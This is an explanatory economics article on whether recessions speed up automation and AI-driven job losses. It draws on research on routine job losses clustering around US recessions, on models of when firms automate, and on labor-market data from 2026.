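# Could a Recession Become the Moment AI Replaces Workers at Scale?

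## Recessions, automation and the question of timing

In the United States, recessions and automation have tended to come together. Over the three decades to 2012, the country lost many of its clerical, production and machine-operating jobs. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2013) that 92 percent of the loss fell within twelve months of a recession. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do parts of many office jobs that earlier machines did not affect, and some economists expect those jobs to be lost mainly around recessions too. Michael Pearce, chief US economist at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, thinks the labor market's adjustment to AI has "barely begun" and probably won't pick up until a downturn, as Pringle reported in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown* (2026).

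A recession gives firms reasons both to delay automation and to speed it up. Many people are looking for work, so a firm that wants a clerk can find one quickly and need not pay much. Falling sales also leave the firm with less cash for new equipment, software and training, and lenders grow more cautious. These are reasons to put automation off until business improves. But automating can also be less disruptive in a recession. A firm with idle staff loses little output while it changes how it works, and a firm that has to cut its payroll anyway may decide not to fill the same posts again. The net effect depends on how large these opposing effects are in practice.

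### What counts as a recession

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization, decides when American recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across most of the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme reading on one criterion can make up for a weak reading on another. The slump of early 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

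A recession runs from the peak, the month when economic activity is highest before a decline, to the trough, the month when it is lowest. The term therefore describes the direction of the economy, not its level, which can stay low long after the recession ends. The 2007–2009 recession ended in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014.

The committee looks at a range of monthly measures, including personal income, payroll employment, consumer spending and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. It rejects the simpler rule often used in newspapers, that a recession is two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. It dated a recession to 2001 although GDP did not fall for two consecutive quarters that year.

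Employment often turns later than the other series. Payrolls kept shrinking for eight months after the June 2009 trough, and the unemployment rate kept rising for 15 months after the March 1991 trough. Anyone counting the jobs lost in a recession has to decide whether to include those months. Jaimovich and Siu's twelve-month margin reasonably includes many of them, but this means that part of their 92 percent fell in what the NBER calls an expansion.

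### Kinds of work and kinds of automation

Suppose a bank buys software that checks loan applications. This is substitution if the bank dismisses some loan officers or hires fewer because the software does their share of the work, and augmentation if the officers stay and each process more applications. The boundary is not firm, since a bank whose officers each do twice the work may soon want fewer of them, unless cheaper loans bring in more borrowers. A count of layoffs will also miss any substitution that happens through reduced hiring.

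Economists who study automation usually sort jobs by whether their tasks follow well-defined instructions. The examples below come from Siu and Jaimovich's *Jobless Recoveries* (2015), a paper for the think tank Third Way.

| Class of job | What the work is like | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | Physical, rule-based | Welding-machine operators, forklift operators |
| Routine cognitive | Mental, rule-based | Secretaries, bookkeeping clerks, bank tellers |
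| Non-routine cognitive | Judgment and problem-solving | Financial analysts, computer programmers, public relations managers |
| Non-routine manual | Physical, varied, often with people | Janitors, home health aides |

Routine jobs sat in the middle of the pay scale. In 2015 they typically required a high school diploma and paid about $30,000 to $40,000 a year for full-time work. About one in three Americans over 16 held a routine job in the mid-1980s, compared with about one in four by the mid-2010s. High-wage and low-wage jobs grew over the same period. Economists call this shift job polarization.

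Job polarization matters to the study of recessions because it has been linked to jobless recoveries, in which output grows while employment stagnates or keeps falling. After the recessions that ended in 1970, 1975 and 1982, employment per head of population began to rise about four months after the trough, on average. After those that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009, it took 21 months. Siu and Jaimovich trace the change to routine jobs, which came back quickly after the earlier recessions but did not come back after the later ones.

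AI exposure, a newer measure, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A high score is therefore as compatible with AI helping workers as with AI replacing them, and it does not show whether jobs will be lost. Exposure also does not follow the classes in the table. In 2015, Siu and Jaimovich described computer programmers as typical non-routine workers, but writing code is now an everyday use of AI.

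Past recessions are an uncertain guide to how AI would affect high-skill jobs. In the recessions that Jaimovich and Siu studied, high-skill employment either did not shrink or recovered soon after output did. If AI eliminated large numbers of analysts and programmers in the next recession, high-skill workers would suffer the kind of lasting job losses that have so far fallen on routine workers.

### Losses brought forward, added or revealed

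The claim that recessions speed up automation can mean at least three things. A recession may bring forward job losses that were coming anyway. It may add losses that would otherwise never have happened. Or it may reveal earlier automation, as firms lay off people whose work software had already taken over.

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. An insurer employs 100 claims clerks, and its software improves at a rate that removes the need for two of them each year. With no recession, 80 clerks remain after ten years. Now put a recession in the third year:

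- If the insurer cuts at once to 80 clerks and makes no further cuts, the recession has brought the losses forward. By the tenth year the headcount is what it would have been anyway.
- If the insurer cuts to 70 and never rehires, the recession has added ten losses.
- Suppose instead that in the first year the insurer had bought software able to do the work of 20 clerks, but kept the clerks on while business was good. Economists call this labor hoarding: a firm keeps workers it does not currently need, because firing and rehiring are costly. When the recession comes the insurer dismisses them, and the automation that it had already paid for shows up in the employment figures.

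Headcount can follow the same path in the last case as in the first, with the only difference being when the insurer bought the software. Bringing forward and adding are competing claims about how many jobs will remain in the long run. Revealing is about when the technology arrived, so it could be true alongside either.

To distinguish job losses that a recession brought forward from losses it added, a researcher needs headcounts by occupation for years after the trough and an estimate of what they would have been without the recession. The simplest way to get that estimate is to extend the earlier trend, but this is not very reliable because the earlier trend also includes recessions. A better way is to compare similar firms or towns that the recession hit unequally. If the hard-hit towns lose more routine jobs at first and the others later lose as many, the recession mainly changed the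 timing. If the gap lasts, the recession probably added losses, although the researcher would still have to show that automation was responsible and that the hard-hit towns had not simply become poorer.

To test whether a recession reveals earlier automation, researchers need dated records of the technology each firm bought or used, matched to its payroll. If the firms that cut the most jobs had installed the technology before the recession began, and few others adopted it during the slump, then the recession exposed automation that had already happened. If purchases of the technology, or job advertisements seeking people who can use it, rose after the recession began, that would suggest the recession itself prompted firms to automate.

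Another possibility to rule out is that automation had nothing to do with it. Routine employment also fell steeply in the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, but then recovered. A drop in routine jobs during a slump is therefore weak evidence for any of the three claims. The failure of those jobs to return is much better evidence of a lasting change, but it does not identify the cause.

The clustering that Jaimovich and Siu found is compatible with all three claims. Their own interpretation, that a steady trend in technology can produce job losses concentrated in downturns, is closest to the claim that recessions bring losses forward. If they are right, a government that prevented a recession would give workers time to retrain or retire but would not save their jobs permanently. If recessions add losses, preventing one would save some jobs permanently. If recessions mostly reveal what firms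 have already done, healthy employment figures during an expansion are less reassuring than they look, because firms may be employing people they already know how to replace.

### The business cycle in late 2026

The United States does not appear to be in a recession. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* gives February 2020 as the most recent peak and April 2020 as the most recent trough. The lack of a newer peak is not strong evidence by itself, because the committee has taken between four and twelve months to announce peaks since 1980. Output is more informative, and official estimates collected in the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) put annualized GDP growth at 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third. The Atlanta Fed's model, which updates its estimate of current-quarter growth as data come in, put fourth-quarter growth at 3.7 percent in early November but only 1.6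 percent on December 8. That would be a clear slowdown, but still growth.

The labor market is harder to interpret. Rainey reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November even though payrolls shrank by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment could fall despite the job losses because the labor force, which counts people who are working or looking for work, shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year.

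Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. The economist Dean Baker was calmer, noting in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months. He said that with almost no net immigration, this is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising.

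On both readings, the smaller labor force limits hiring. But some people may have stopped looking for work because firms had stopped hiring. Siu and Jaimovich described something similar after 2009, when the unemployment rate fell largely because people had left the labor force. The November figures alone do not show which is happening now. Still, the share of adults in work is a safer guide to whether AI is replacing workers than the unemployment rate, which excludes people who have stopped looking.

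Unemployment in Europe is higher and has been rising slowly. Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026) shows that between October 2025 and October 2026 the rate rose from 6.3 to 6.6 percent in the euro area, from 3.8 to 4.1 in Germany, from 8.0 to 8.3 in France, from 10.2 to 10.3 in Spain and from 5.7 to 6.5 in Italy, the largest rise of the four big economies. Apart from Italy's, these increases are small and look more like a slow softening than a slump. But unemployment tends to lag output, so a mild recession could have just begun without showing in these figures yet. The wider mood is fairly steady. In a World Economic Forum survey covered in Gibson's *Chief economists expect global economy to stabilise, but …* (2026), 56 percent of chief economists expected the global outlook to hold or improve.

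Estimates of the risk of an American recession are low. The New York Fed put the chance of one before October 2027 at 12.4 percent, Pringle reported in November. The estimate is based on the gap between interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt, so weak hiring or heavy borrowing by AI companies affects it only to the extent that bond investors have taken them into account. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, and in September and October the indicator was at zero. Chinn's *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (2026) reports that professional forecasters also expect continued growth and see little chance of a negative quarter.

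Pearce, too, expects 2027 to be a strong year, but expects the next recession to be "deeper and more painful" because government deficits and interest payments would leave less money to cushion it. A poll of macroeconomists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School, which the economics blog Econbrowser covered in *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), suggests a longer wait, with 2029 or later the most common answer for when the next recession will start. By then AI systems will probably be much more capable than the ones firms are now learning to use. Respondents thought the most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending, which would leave the companies selling the technology short of money at the same time as their customers.

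## Why a firm might replace workers when sales fall

When a firm replaces staff with software, its restructuring cost consists of what it spends on software, advice and training, plus the profit it loses while people learn the new system and orders go out late. A recession may have little effect on the price of software, but it reduces the profit lost to the disruption. The argument that slumps are a good time to automate rests mainly on this reduction.

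In its simplest form, the firm should restructure now if the labor it will save, discounted to today's money, is worth more than the outlay plus the profit lost during the disruption:

S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)ᵀ > K + D

Here S is the yearly saving on labor, T is the number of years the saving lasts, r is the interest rate, K is the outlay and D is the lost profit.

A hypothetical distributor could save $300,000 a year for five years by automating its order desk. The automation would cost $900,000, plus three months' profit lost to the changeover.

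| Situation | Annual profit | Interest rate | Value of the saving | Restructuring cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | $2 million | 10% | $1.14 million | $1.4 million | Wait |
| Slump | $400,000 | 10% | $1.14 million | $1.0 million | Act |
| Slump with costly credit | $400,000 | 16% | $0.98 million | $1.0 million | Wait |

At 10 percent interest, the distributor replaces workers once its annual profit drops below about $950,000. In the slump, it goes back to waiting if the interest rate rises above about 15 percent. A recession can easily lower the distributor's profit and raise its interest rate at the same time.

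The rule compares automating now with never automating, but a firm can also automate later. With annual profit of $900,000, the distributor would gain only about $12,000 by automating today. If it expected profit to fall to $400,000 next year, it could gain about $137,000 by waiting until then. A firm that sees a recession coming may therefore put off automating even when it is already profitable to do so. In *On the Timing and Efficiency of Creative Destruction*, the economists Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour similarly argue that an efficient economy would concentrate both the creation and the destruction of jobs in downturns, when moving people and equipment sacrifices the least output.

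### Staff the firm no longer needs

A firm can make some job cuts in a slump without spending anything, because it already has more workers than it needs. If it keeps them, output per worker falls. US productivity growth followed this pattern until the mid-1980s, rising and falling with output growth. Van Zandweghe finds in *Why Have the Dynamics of Labor Productivity Changed?* that the link has since weakened. One would expect this if firms had become quicker to lay off workers.

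Berger (2012), in *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries*, proposes a model in which firms grow "fat" in booms and lay off their least productive workers in recessions. They start the recovery with a leaner staff and can meet rising demand for a while without hiring. The model accounts for 55 percent of the weakening in the link between productivity and output, and generates a four-quarter jobless recovery after the 2007–2009 recession.

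Firms could presumably have done this before the 1980s too. To explain the change, Berger points to the decline of unions, which made it cheaper for firms to choose whom to fire. *More on countercyclical restructuring and ZMP* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Berger's finding that in states and industries where union coverage fell by a larger percentage, productivity's tendency to rise and fall with the business cycle also weakened more. Berger calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because states and industries that lost union members quickly may have been changing in other ways that also made firms readier to cut staff.

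Koenders and Rogerson, in the St. Louis Fed's *Productivity, Labor, and the Business Cycle* (2005), look at how managers spend their time. In their model, a growing organization accumulates workers whose tasks are duplicated or unnecessary. In each period, the manager can either run production or reorganize. Reorganizing raises the labor needed for each unit of output in that period, but it gives the organization a fixed chance of eliminating the waste by the next one. The future gain is the same whether demand is strong or weak today, while the extra labor needed during the reorganization rises with the amount the organization wants to produce. Managers therefore put off reorganizing until demand falls below some threshold.

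After a long expansion, many organizations have put off reorganizing. Attempts to reorganize can also fail and need repeating, so firms keep shedding workers after output has begun to recover. Koenders and Rogerson checked this against the recession of 1969–70, which, like those of 1990–91 and 2001, followed an unusually long expansion. They found a similarly slow recovery in employment.

That is one extra case, and Siu and Jaimovich group the 1970 recovery with the quick ones. The 2007–2009 recession also fits the theory poorly. The expansion before it lasted about six years, compared with ten for the 1990s expansion, yet jobs recovered very slowly. The depth of the recession may explain much of that.

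In both of these models, firms dismiss people they did not need, and no machine takes over the work. The models therefore explain why payrolls might shrink suddenly in a slump, but they do not show that automation plays any part. A manager looking for unnecessary jobs during a slump may well also consider which jobs software could do, but neither model includes that step.

### When weak firms close

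New methods can also spread without any firm changing how it works, if firms with old methods close and firms with newer ones take their customers. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this "creative destruction". In *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions*, Caballero and Hammour modeled it as new production units with up-to-date methods continuously replacing outdated ones. The outdated units are the most likely to become unprofitable when demand falls, so a recession should clear them out.

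But recessions also discourage people from opening new businesses, which spares old ones some competition. Caballero and Hammour say that the drop in openings can "insulate" outdated units from the fall in demand. If the cost per unit rises steeply when many open at once, investors spread openings over time, so new units keep arriving during the slump and more old ones have to close. Otherwise, openings can fall enough to protect the old units.

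The evidence that recessions clear out weak firms is mixed. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found in *Reallocation in the Great Recession* that in earlier American downturns, jobs moved between producers faster than usual and this movement raised productivity more than usual. In the Great Recession of 2007–2009, the movement slowed and raised productivity less than in earlier recessions.

In *Cyclical Worker Flows*, Haltiwanger, Hyatt and colleagues (2022) used records linking American workers to their employers and found that recessions both help and hinder the shift of workers toward more productive firms. In recessions, low-productivity firms lose a disproportionate number of workers to nonemployment. But high-productivity firms grow in expansions mainly by hiring workers away from less productive ones, and this hiring collapses when a recession comes.

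Caballero and Hammour later came to doubt that recessions speed up renewal overall. In *The Cost of Recessions Revisited*, they combine theory with evidence on job flows and conclude that, cumulatively, recessions reduce restructuring. A recession can therefore close many firms at once and still leave less change over the whole cycle. For automation, this means failing firms may destroy old jobs quickly while the firms that would have used newer methods take years to appear.

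### A model of firms switching technology

*Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2018) adds automation to a model of the business cycle to explain Jaimovich and Siu's finding that routine job losses cluster around recessions. In a later version of their work, Jaimovich and Siu found that 88 percent of routine job losses since the mid-1980s occurred around recessions.

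In the model, firms that produce goods can use an old technology or a new one. Both need capital, high-skill workers and low-skill workers, but in different proportions. Low-skill workers, who do the routine jobs in these firms, receive 55 percent of the wage bill under the old technology and 17 percent under the new one. Other low-skill workers do non-routine manual jobs, such as cleaning, which neither technology affects directly. The old technology's productivity stays constant. The new technology arrives in the mid-1980s with a tenth of that productivity and reaches 1.5 times it over 75 years.

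A firm that tries to switch produces nothing for a year. It hires high-skill workers and rents equipment to reorganize the business, and the more of these it uses, the likelier it is to succeed. With the numbers that Kopytov and colleagues chose, the chance of success is about one in three each year, so a switch takes three years on average. Rearranging their equations gives the condition for trying:

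chance of success × discounted gain from having the new technology > cost of reorganizing + profit from producing with the old technology this year

This is the distributor's rule with an added risk that the reorganization fails. A recession lowers this year's profit and makes workers and equipment cheaper to hire for the reorganization, so more firms try to switch. Low wages also give low-skill workers a reason to leave their jobs and train. When the reorganized firms start producing again, they want more high-skill workers and fewer routine workers, so many routine jobs do not come back. Switching also deepens the recession, because reorganization and training take up people and equipment that could have been producing goods.

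Kopytov and colleagues took some of the model's numbers from earlier research and set others to match American data, including the volatility of output and college enrollment in 1985. They chose the path of the new technology to fit long-run trends in routine and non-routine employment. They then simulated the Great Recession as a single unexpected shock 23 years after the technology arrived, large enough to reduce output by almost 10 percent.

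The actual share of workers in routine jobs fell by 1.90 percentage points between the last quarter of 2007 and the last quarter of 2008. In the model, it falls by 1.43 points with the recession shock, more than double the 0.61-point fall without it. But even without the shock, the model's routine share reaches the observed level by 2012. If the model is right, the Great Recession brought job losses forward by a few years at most and caused hardly any additional ones.

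The 2012 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model could hardly have produced a different one. The new technology improves on a fixed schedule regardless of the economy, and the shock fades with time, so a recession can do little except change the timing. Kopytov and colleagues also fitted that schedule to employment trends that already include the jobs lost around recessions, so the path meant to show an economy without the Great Recession includes some of those losses.

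The size of the effect also depends on how hard it is to switch. In Kopytov and colleagues' model, a recession led to a large increase in firms with the new technology when adoption took few resources, but only a slight increase when it took many. AI would fit the first case to the extent that it reduces the resources needed to switch. Recessions have this effect only while firms are still adopting the technology. After adoption was complete, a slump of the same size led to much less disruption.

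Other evidence gives the theory some support. Kopytov and colleagues cite research by Zhang, who found that firms relying heavily on routine labor cut routine jobs and invested more in machines during crises. Their own data show that American investment in software and information equipment fell much less in the Great Recession than investment in buildings. Worldwide shipments of industrial robots dropped in 2009 and then rose sharply. But investment in software and information equipment still fell, and the robot shipments suggest that adoption was fastest during the recovery. The model allows for such a delay, since firms that start switching in a slump finish later.

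In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where he teaches, the paper's co-author Nikolai Roussanov acknowledged two gaps in its model. Firms may find it hard to restructure if a recession also makes it harder to raise money. And although college enrollment jumped in the Great Recession, as the model predicts, many people who left the labor force did not retrain. In the model, every low-skill worker is either working or training.

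### Credit, demand and cheaper labor

Tight credit can cancel the advantage of a slump, as the third row of the distributor's table shows. A nervous bank may charge higher interest or, worse, refuse to lend at all. Lower profit makes disruption less costly, but it also leaves the firm with less cash to pay for the change itself. A distributor earning $400,000 a year would need more than two years' profit to cover a $900,000 outlay without a loan.

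Weak demand reduces the saving from automation as well as the cost. With fewer orders, the order desk needs fewer people, so software replaces less labor. How much this matters depends on how long the slump lasts. Suppose it reduces the first year's saving from $300,000 to $200,000 and business then returns to normal. The five years of savings are still worth about $1.05 million, and the distributor goes ahead. If it expects to save only $250,000 in each of the five years, the total is worth about $950,000 and it waits. The case for automating in a slump is therefore strongest when managers expect the slump to be short, because the disruption comes while profit is low and most of the saving comes after sales have recovered.

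If a fall in sales lasts, a firm may simply shrink. Figura and Wascher (2008), in *The Causes and Consequences of Economic Restructuring*, studied industries that made large, permanent job cuts in the early 2000s and traced the cuts largely to shifts in demand between industries. Permanent job losses around a recession therefore need not come from new technology.

Cheaper labor has a similar effect. Suppose the distributor's $300,000 annual saving is $400,000 in pay minus $100,000 to run the software. If pay fell by 10 percent for all five years, the saving would drop to $260,000 a year, worth about $986,000 in total, and the firm would wait, but it would still automate if pay fell for only one year. Pay seldom falls that far for that long, so low wages alone are unlikely to stop many clearly worthwhile projects. Easier hiring may matter more for firms that were considering automation because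 they could not fill vacancies.

### Evidence that adoption slows in recessions

These opposing forces appear to have been stronger for most technologies in the past. For *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence* (2019), Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues collected data on how 26 production technologies spread between 1947 and 2003, 21 of them in Britain and five in the United States. The technologies include computer typesetting, numerically controlled machine tools, continuous casting of steel and CT scanners.

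For each technology and year, the researchers divided the number of firms that had adopted the technology by the number that had not, and measured how fast this ratio grew. Because new technologies usually spread fastest at first, the researchers adjusted for each technology's age before comparing this growth with the state of the economy. For every 1 percent that output per person was below its trend, the ratio grew about four percentage points a year more slowly, with estimates between 3.6 and 4.1.

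For example, if 20 out of 100 firms use a technology and about five more would adopt it in a normal year, only about two more would adopt it in a year when output is 5 percent below trend.

More recent figures also suggest that firms adopt new technology more slowly in downturns. Anzoategui and colleagues found that the average speed at which broadband, online buying and online selling spread among British firms fell by 75 percent in the 2008–2009 downturn. In the United States, universities' income from licensing new technologies to companies moved closely with GDP and had not recovered by 2014. American companies also spend less on research and development in recessions, so there may be fewer new technologies to adopt some years later.

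Anzoategui and colleagues then estimated how this affected productivity, using a model in which both research and adoption respond to economic conditions. Between 2005 and 2015, American productivity fell by about 8 percentage points relative to its earlier trend, and slower innovation and adoption explain about 6 of them. The decline before 2008 came mainly from less productive research, so the recession caused only part of the drop. After 2007, the main cause was a financial shock that made investment more expensive and led firms to adopt new technology more slowly, as happens to the distributor when its interest rate rises from 10 to 16 percent.

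The damage varies between recessions. US firms adopted new technology very slowly during the 1981–82 recession, but output then recovered quickly and productivity suffered no visible lasting harm. Anzoategui and colleagues credit much of this to aggressive government spending and interest-rate policy. After 2009, interest rates were already near zero and political disputes limited spending, so adoption stayed low for years. In their model, the stock of available but unadopted technologies was larger after the Great Recession than at any other time in the period studied, so much of the delayed adoption could still happen once business improved.

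The figures for the 26 technologies are the best direct evidence against the idea that firms automate more in recessions, but they do not settle the question for technologies that replace workers. Broadband and CT scanners, for example, are not mainly ways to cut payroll. A firm with falling sales might cancel most of its new projects and keep the few that quickly reduce its wage bill. Overall adoption would then slow while firms kept replacing workers at the same pace or faster, and the figures do not separate these two trends.

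Firms also differ in how much they depend on lenders. Anzoategui and colleagues cite research that found the most productive firms in rich countries pulled further ahead of the rest during the Great Recession. They take this as a sign that leading firms kept innovating while others fell behind in adopting new technology. If the distributor had $900,000 in the bank, it could automate while its order desk was quiet, without the 16 percent loan. Its competitors without savings would have to wait. A firm that already owned the software, like the insurer in the earlier example, could cut its staff without borrowing, even while adoption slowed elsewhere.

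## When American routine jobs disappeared, 1967 to 2017

Jaimovich and Siu based their argument in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* on counts of workers, not on records of technology. They first circulated the paper in 2012, revised it in 2018 and published it in a journal in 2020. The 2018 NBER revision covers July 1967 to December 2017, so it includes the recessions after which routine jobs came back and those after which they did not.

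### Counting routine jobs

The counts come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Jaimovich and Siu group workers by occupation and divide the number in each group by the population aged 16 and over, so that population growth doesn't hide a decline. They also smooth the monthly figures to remove fluctuations lasting less than 18 months, which may blur the exact month of a turning point.

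Their routine class includes all sales, office, production, transport, construction and repair occupations, so truck drivers and roofers count as routine workers. No computer of the 1990s could drive a truck or fix a roof, so the class is only a loose guide to what machines could do then. Routine jobs made up about 56 percent of employment in 1982 and 42 percent in 2017.

Routine employment per person fell by 29 log points, or about 25 percent, between a peak in 1990 and the end of 2017. A change in log points is 100 times the change in the natural logarithm, which is close to the percentage change only when the change is small.

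Log points are useful here because they add up. Two successive falls of 10 percent make a total fall of 19 percent, not 20. Measured in log points, each of those falls is 10.5 and the total is 21. Economists can therefore divide a long decline into periods and work out what share of it occurred in each.

### The 88 percent figure

Jaimovich and Siu found that 88 percent of the 29-log-point fall occurred within what they call a "12 month window" of recessions. The phrase is easy to misread as twelve months on either side. Each window actually starts six months before the peak and ends six months after the trough, with the whole recession in between. The dates of the three recessions in NBER's chronology give these windows:

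| Recession | Peak to trough | Window | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 8 months | January 1990 to September 1991 | 20 months |
| 2001 | 8 months | September 2000 to May 2002 | 20 months |
| 2007–09 | 18 months | June 2007 to December 2009 | 30 months |

Together the windows cover 70 of the 336 months from 1990 through 2017, or about 21 percent. Routine employment fell by about 25.5 log points in those months and by only 3.5 in the other 266. Nearly half of the loss inside the windows came between the peak and trough of the 2007–2009 recession.

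The earlier version, *The Trend is the Cycle* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012), used the same windows to calculate its 92 percent. Its data ran only to the end of 2011, when the total fall was 28 log points. Routine employment fell a little further over the next six years without a recession, which lowered the share.

Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), misquoted the figure in a speech. According to the text in the IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), she said that "nearly 90 percent of automation related job losses" in the United States had come in "the first year of recessions". But Jaimovich and Siu counted every net loss of routine jobs, whether the employer had bought software, moved production abroad or lost customers. The household survey does not measure automation directly, so they could not have calculated Gopinath's figure from it. The periods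 they measured also last 20 to 30 months and begin before the recession does, so "the first year" makes the losses look more sudden than they were.

Brookings' *The robots are ready as the COVID-19 recession spreads* also misquotes Jaimovich and Siu, saying that routine occupations accounted for 88 percent of job losses in the three recessions. Their figures for that share are 89, 91 and 94 percent. The 88 percent figure is close to these but measures something else. Routine jobs made up an even larger share of the losses in the recessions of the 1970s, when the jobs soon came back, so a high share is not a sign of automation.

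The correct figure can also mislead. Suppose routine employment in a country drifts down by one log point a year for 28 years. Each of three recessions removes another five log points, and the following expansion restores all five, so the recessions cause no lasting loss. Over recession windows totaling 70 months, employment would still fall by about 21 log points, equal to 74 percent of the 28-point overall decline. Almost six of those points would come from the steady drift and 15 from the temporary drops.

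Routine employment in the United States kept falling in the two years after each trough, by a further 1.8 percent after 1991, 2.8 percent after 2001 and 2.3 percent after 2009. In the imaginary country, it would rise for a while as each expansion restored the lost jobs.

### Jobs that stopped coming back

The table compares the quick recoveries in total employment before 1990 with the slow ones since. It shows how long employment per person kept falling after each recession's trough and how long it took to return to its level at the trough, which was still well below its level before the recession. Jaimovich and Siu leave out the 1980 recession because the next one began too soon for them to study the recovery.

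| Year of trough | Months until employment turned up | Months until it regained its trough level | Routine share of jobs lost, peak to trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6 | 16 | 97% |
| 1975 | 4 | 10 | 97% |
| 1982 | 2 | 4 | 145% |
| 1991 | 17 | 31 | 89% |
| 2001 | 23 | 55 | 91% |
| 2009 | 23 | 76 | 94% |

The routine share for 1982 is above 100 percent because non-routine employment grew during that recession. Output recovered at a similar pace in both periods, taking an average of seven months to regain half its loss after the three earlier recessions and nine months after the three later ones.

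To find out how much of the delay came from routine jobs, Jaimovich and Siu calculated what would have happened if those jobs had recovered as they used to. They averaged the path of routine employment over the two years after the 1970, 1975 and 1982 troughs. This average path starts to rise in the fifth month. They scaled it to match the size of the drop after each later recession, then added the actual number of non-routine workers.

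In this counterfactual, total employment starts rising 5, 5 and 7 months after the troughs of 1991, 2001 and 2009, instead of the actual 17, 23 and 23. It regains its trough level within 10, 10 and 18 months. Jaimovich and Siu also tried the reverse, giving non-routine jobs their old pattern of recovery and leaving routine jobs as they were. In that case, employment shows no clear recovery after any of the three recessions.

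This accounting exercise shows which kinds of jobs were missing but not why. Routine jobs made up about half of all employment, so restoring them was likely to restore much of the total, whatever had kept them from recovering. The calculation also leaves non-routine employment unchanged, although some people might not have moved into non-routine work if their old jobs had returned.

It also compares only three recoveries with three others, and the recoveries differed in other ways. Anzoategui and colleagues attribute much of the quick rebound after 1982 to government policy. In the 2009 recovery, unusually, non-routine employment also kept falling, by 1.8 percent in the 16 months after the trough.

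State figures add more cases, although states in the same national recession are not independent tests. Jaimovich and Siu identified 34 states that had a recession around 1982 and 35 that had one around 2009. In the two years after the 1982 recession, jobs per person in the median state rose by 156 percent of the amount lost. After 2009, they fell further in the median state, by 25 percent of the amount already lost, and employment rose in only eight states. Routine employment followed the same pattern. In the median state, it rose by 141 percent of the amount lost after 1982, but fell by a further 18 percent of that amount after 2009.

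### Manufacturing, construction and education

Manufacturing accounts for only 37 percent of the routine jobs lost since 1990, even though routine jobs are common in factories and manufacturing employment also stopped recovering from recessions after the 1980s. In the rest of the economy, routine employment fell by 22 log points, or about 20 percent.

Jaimovich and Siu also repeated their counterfactual for manufacturing, assuming factory jobs had recovered as they did after the earlier recessions. Employment would then have regained its 1991 trough level after 23 months instead of 31. After 2001 and 2009, it would still have been below its trough level two years later. The same exercise made almost no difference for construction, which accounts for only 6 percent of the routine jobs lost.

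Foote and Ryan found in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle* that middle-skill jobs have traditionally risen and fallen more with the economy than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ many middle-skill workers. Industry differences therefore help explain why routine workers lose their jobs in recessions, but not why those jobs stopped coming back.

Education alone does not seem to explain the loss of routine jobs. People without a college education are more likely to lose their jobs in recessions, and their share of the labor force has shrunk, but employment also depended heavily on the type of job among workers with similar education. Among workers whose education ended with high school, routine employment fell by 13.2 percent in the 2007–2009 recession, while non-routine employment fell by 0.5 percent. Among people with some college but no four-year degree,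 routine employment per person has fallen by 7 percent since 1990, while non-routine employment has risen by 24 percent.

Jaimovich and Siu also plotted office and sales jobs separately from manual ones, and both kinds disappeared mainly in recessions. The office jobs are the closest precedent for AI because they show that the pattern extended beyond physical work.

### Grouping jobs by how employment moves

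All of these results depend on which occupations count as routine. Gaggl and Kaufmann (2019), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, grouped occupations without using information about their tasks. They used a statistical model to find which of 21 occupation groups had quarterly employment per person that rose and fell together between 1976 and 2013.

The model worked best with two clusters, which almost match the routine and non-routine classes. The shrinking cluster included machine operators, construction workers, drivers, mechanics, salespeople and, with less certainty, office support workers. The growing cluster included managers, professionals and most service workers. A few service occupations could have belonged to either cluster.

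Gaggl and Kaufmann used a model in which each cluster could grow at different rates in recessions and expansions, and those rates could change once. They estimated that the change came at the 1990–91 recession. They had chosen to allow a single change after seeing the shift on a chart, so the date is not fully independent evidence.

| Growth in employment per person, per quarter | Before the break | After the break |
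|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs, recessions | −0.70% | −1.24% |
| Routine jobs, expansions | 0.16% | −0.03% |
| Non-routine jobs, recessions | 0.40% | 0.23% |
| Non-routine jobs, expansions | 1.06% | 0.54% |

If a steady decline had simply begun around 1990 on top of an ordinary business cycle, as in the imaginary country, growth in routine jobs should have dropped by about the same amount in recessions and expansions. It dropped by 0.54 points a quarter in recessions and only 0.19 in expansions, which suggests that recessions themselves became more damaging to routine jobs.

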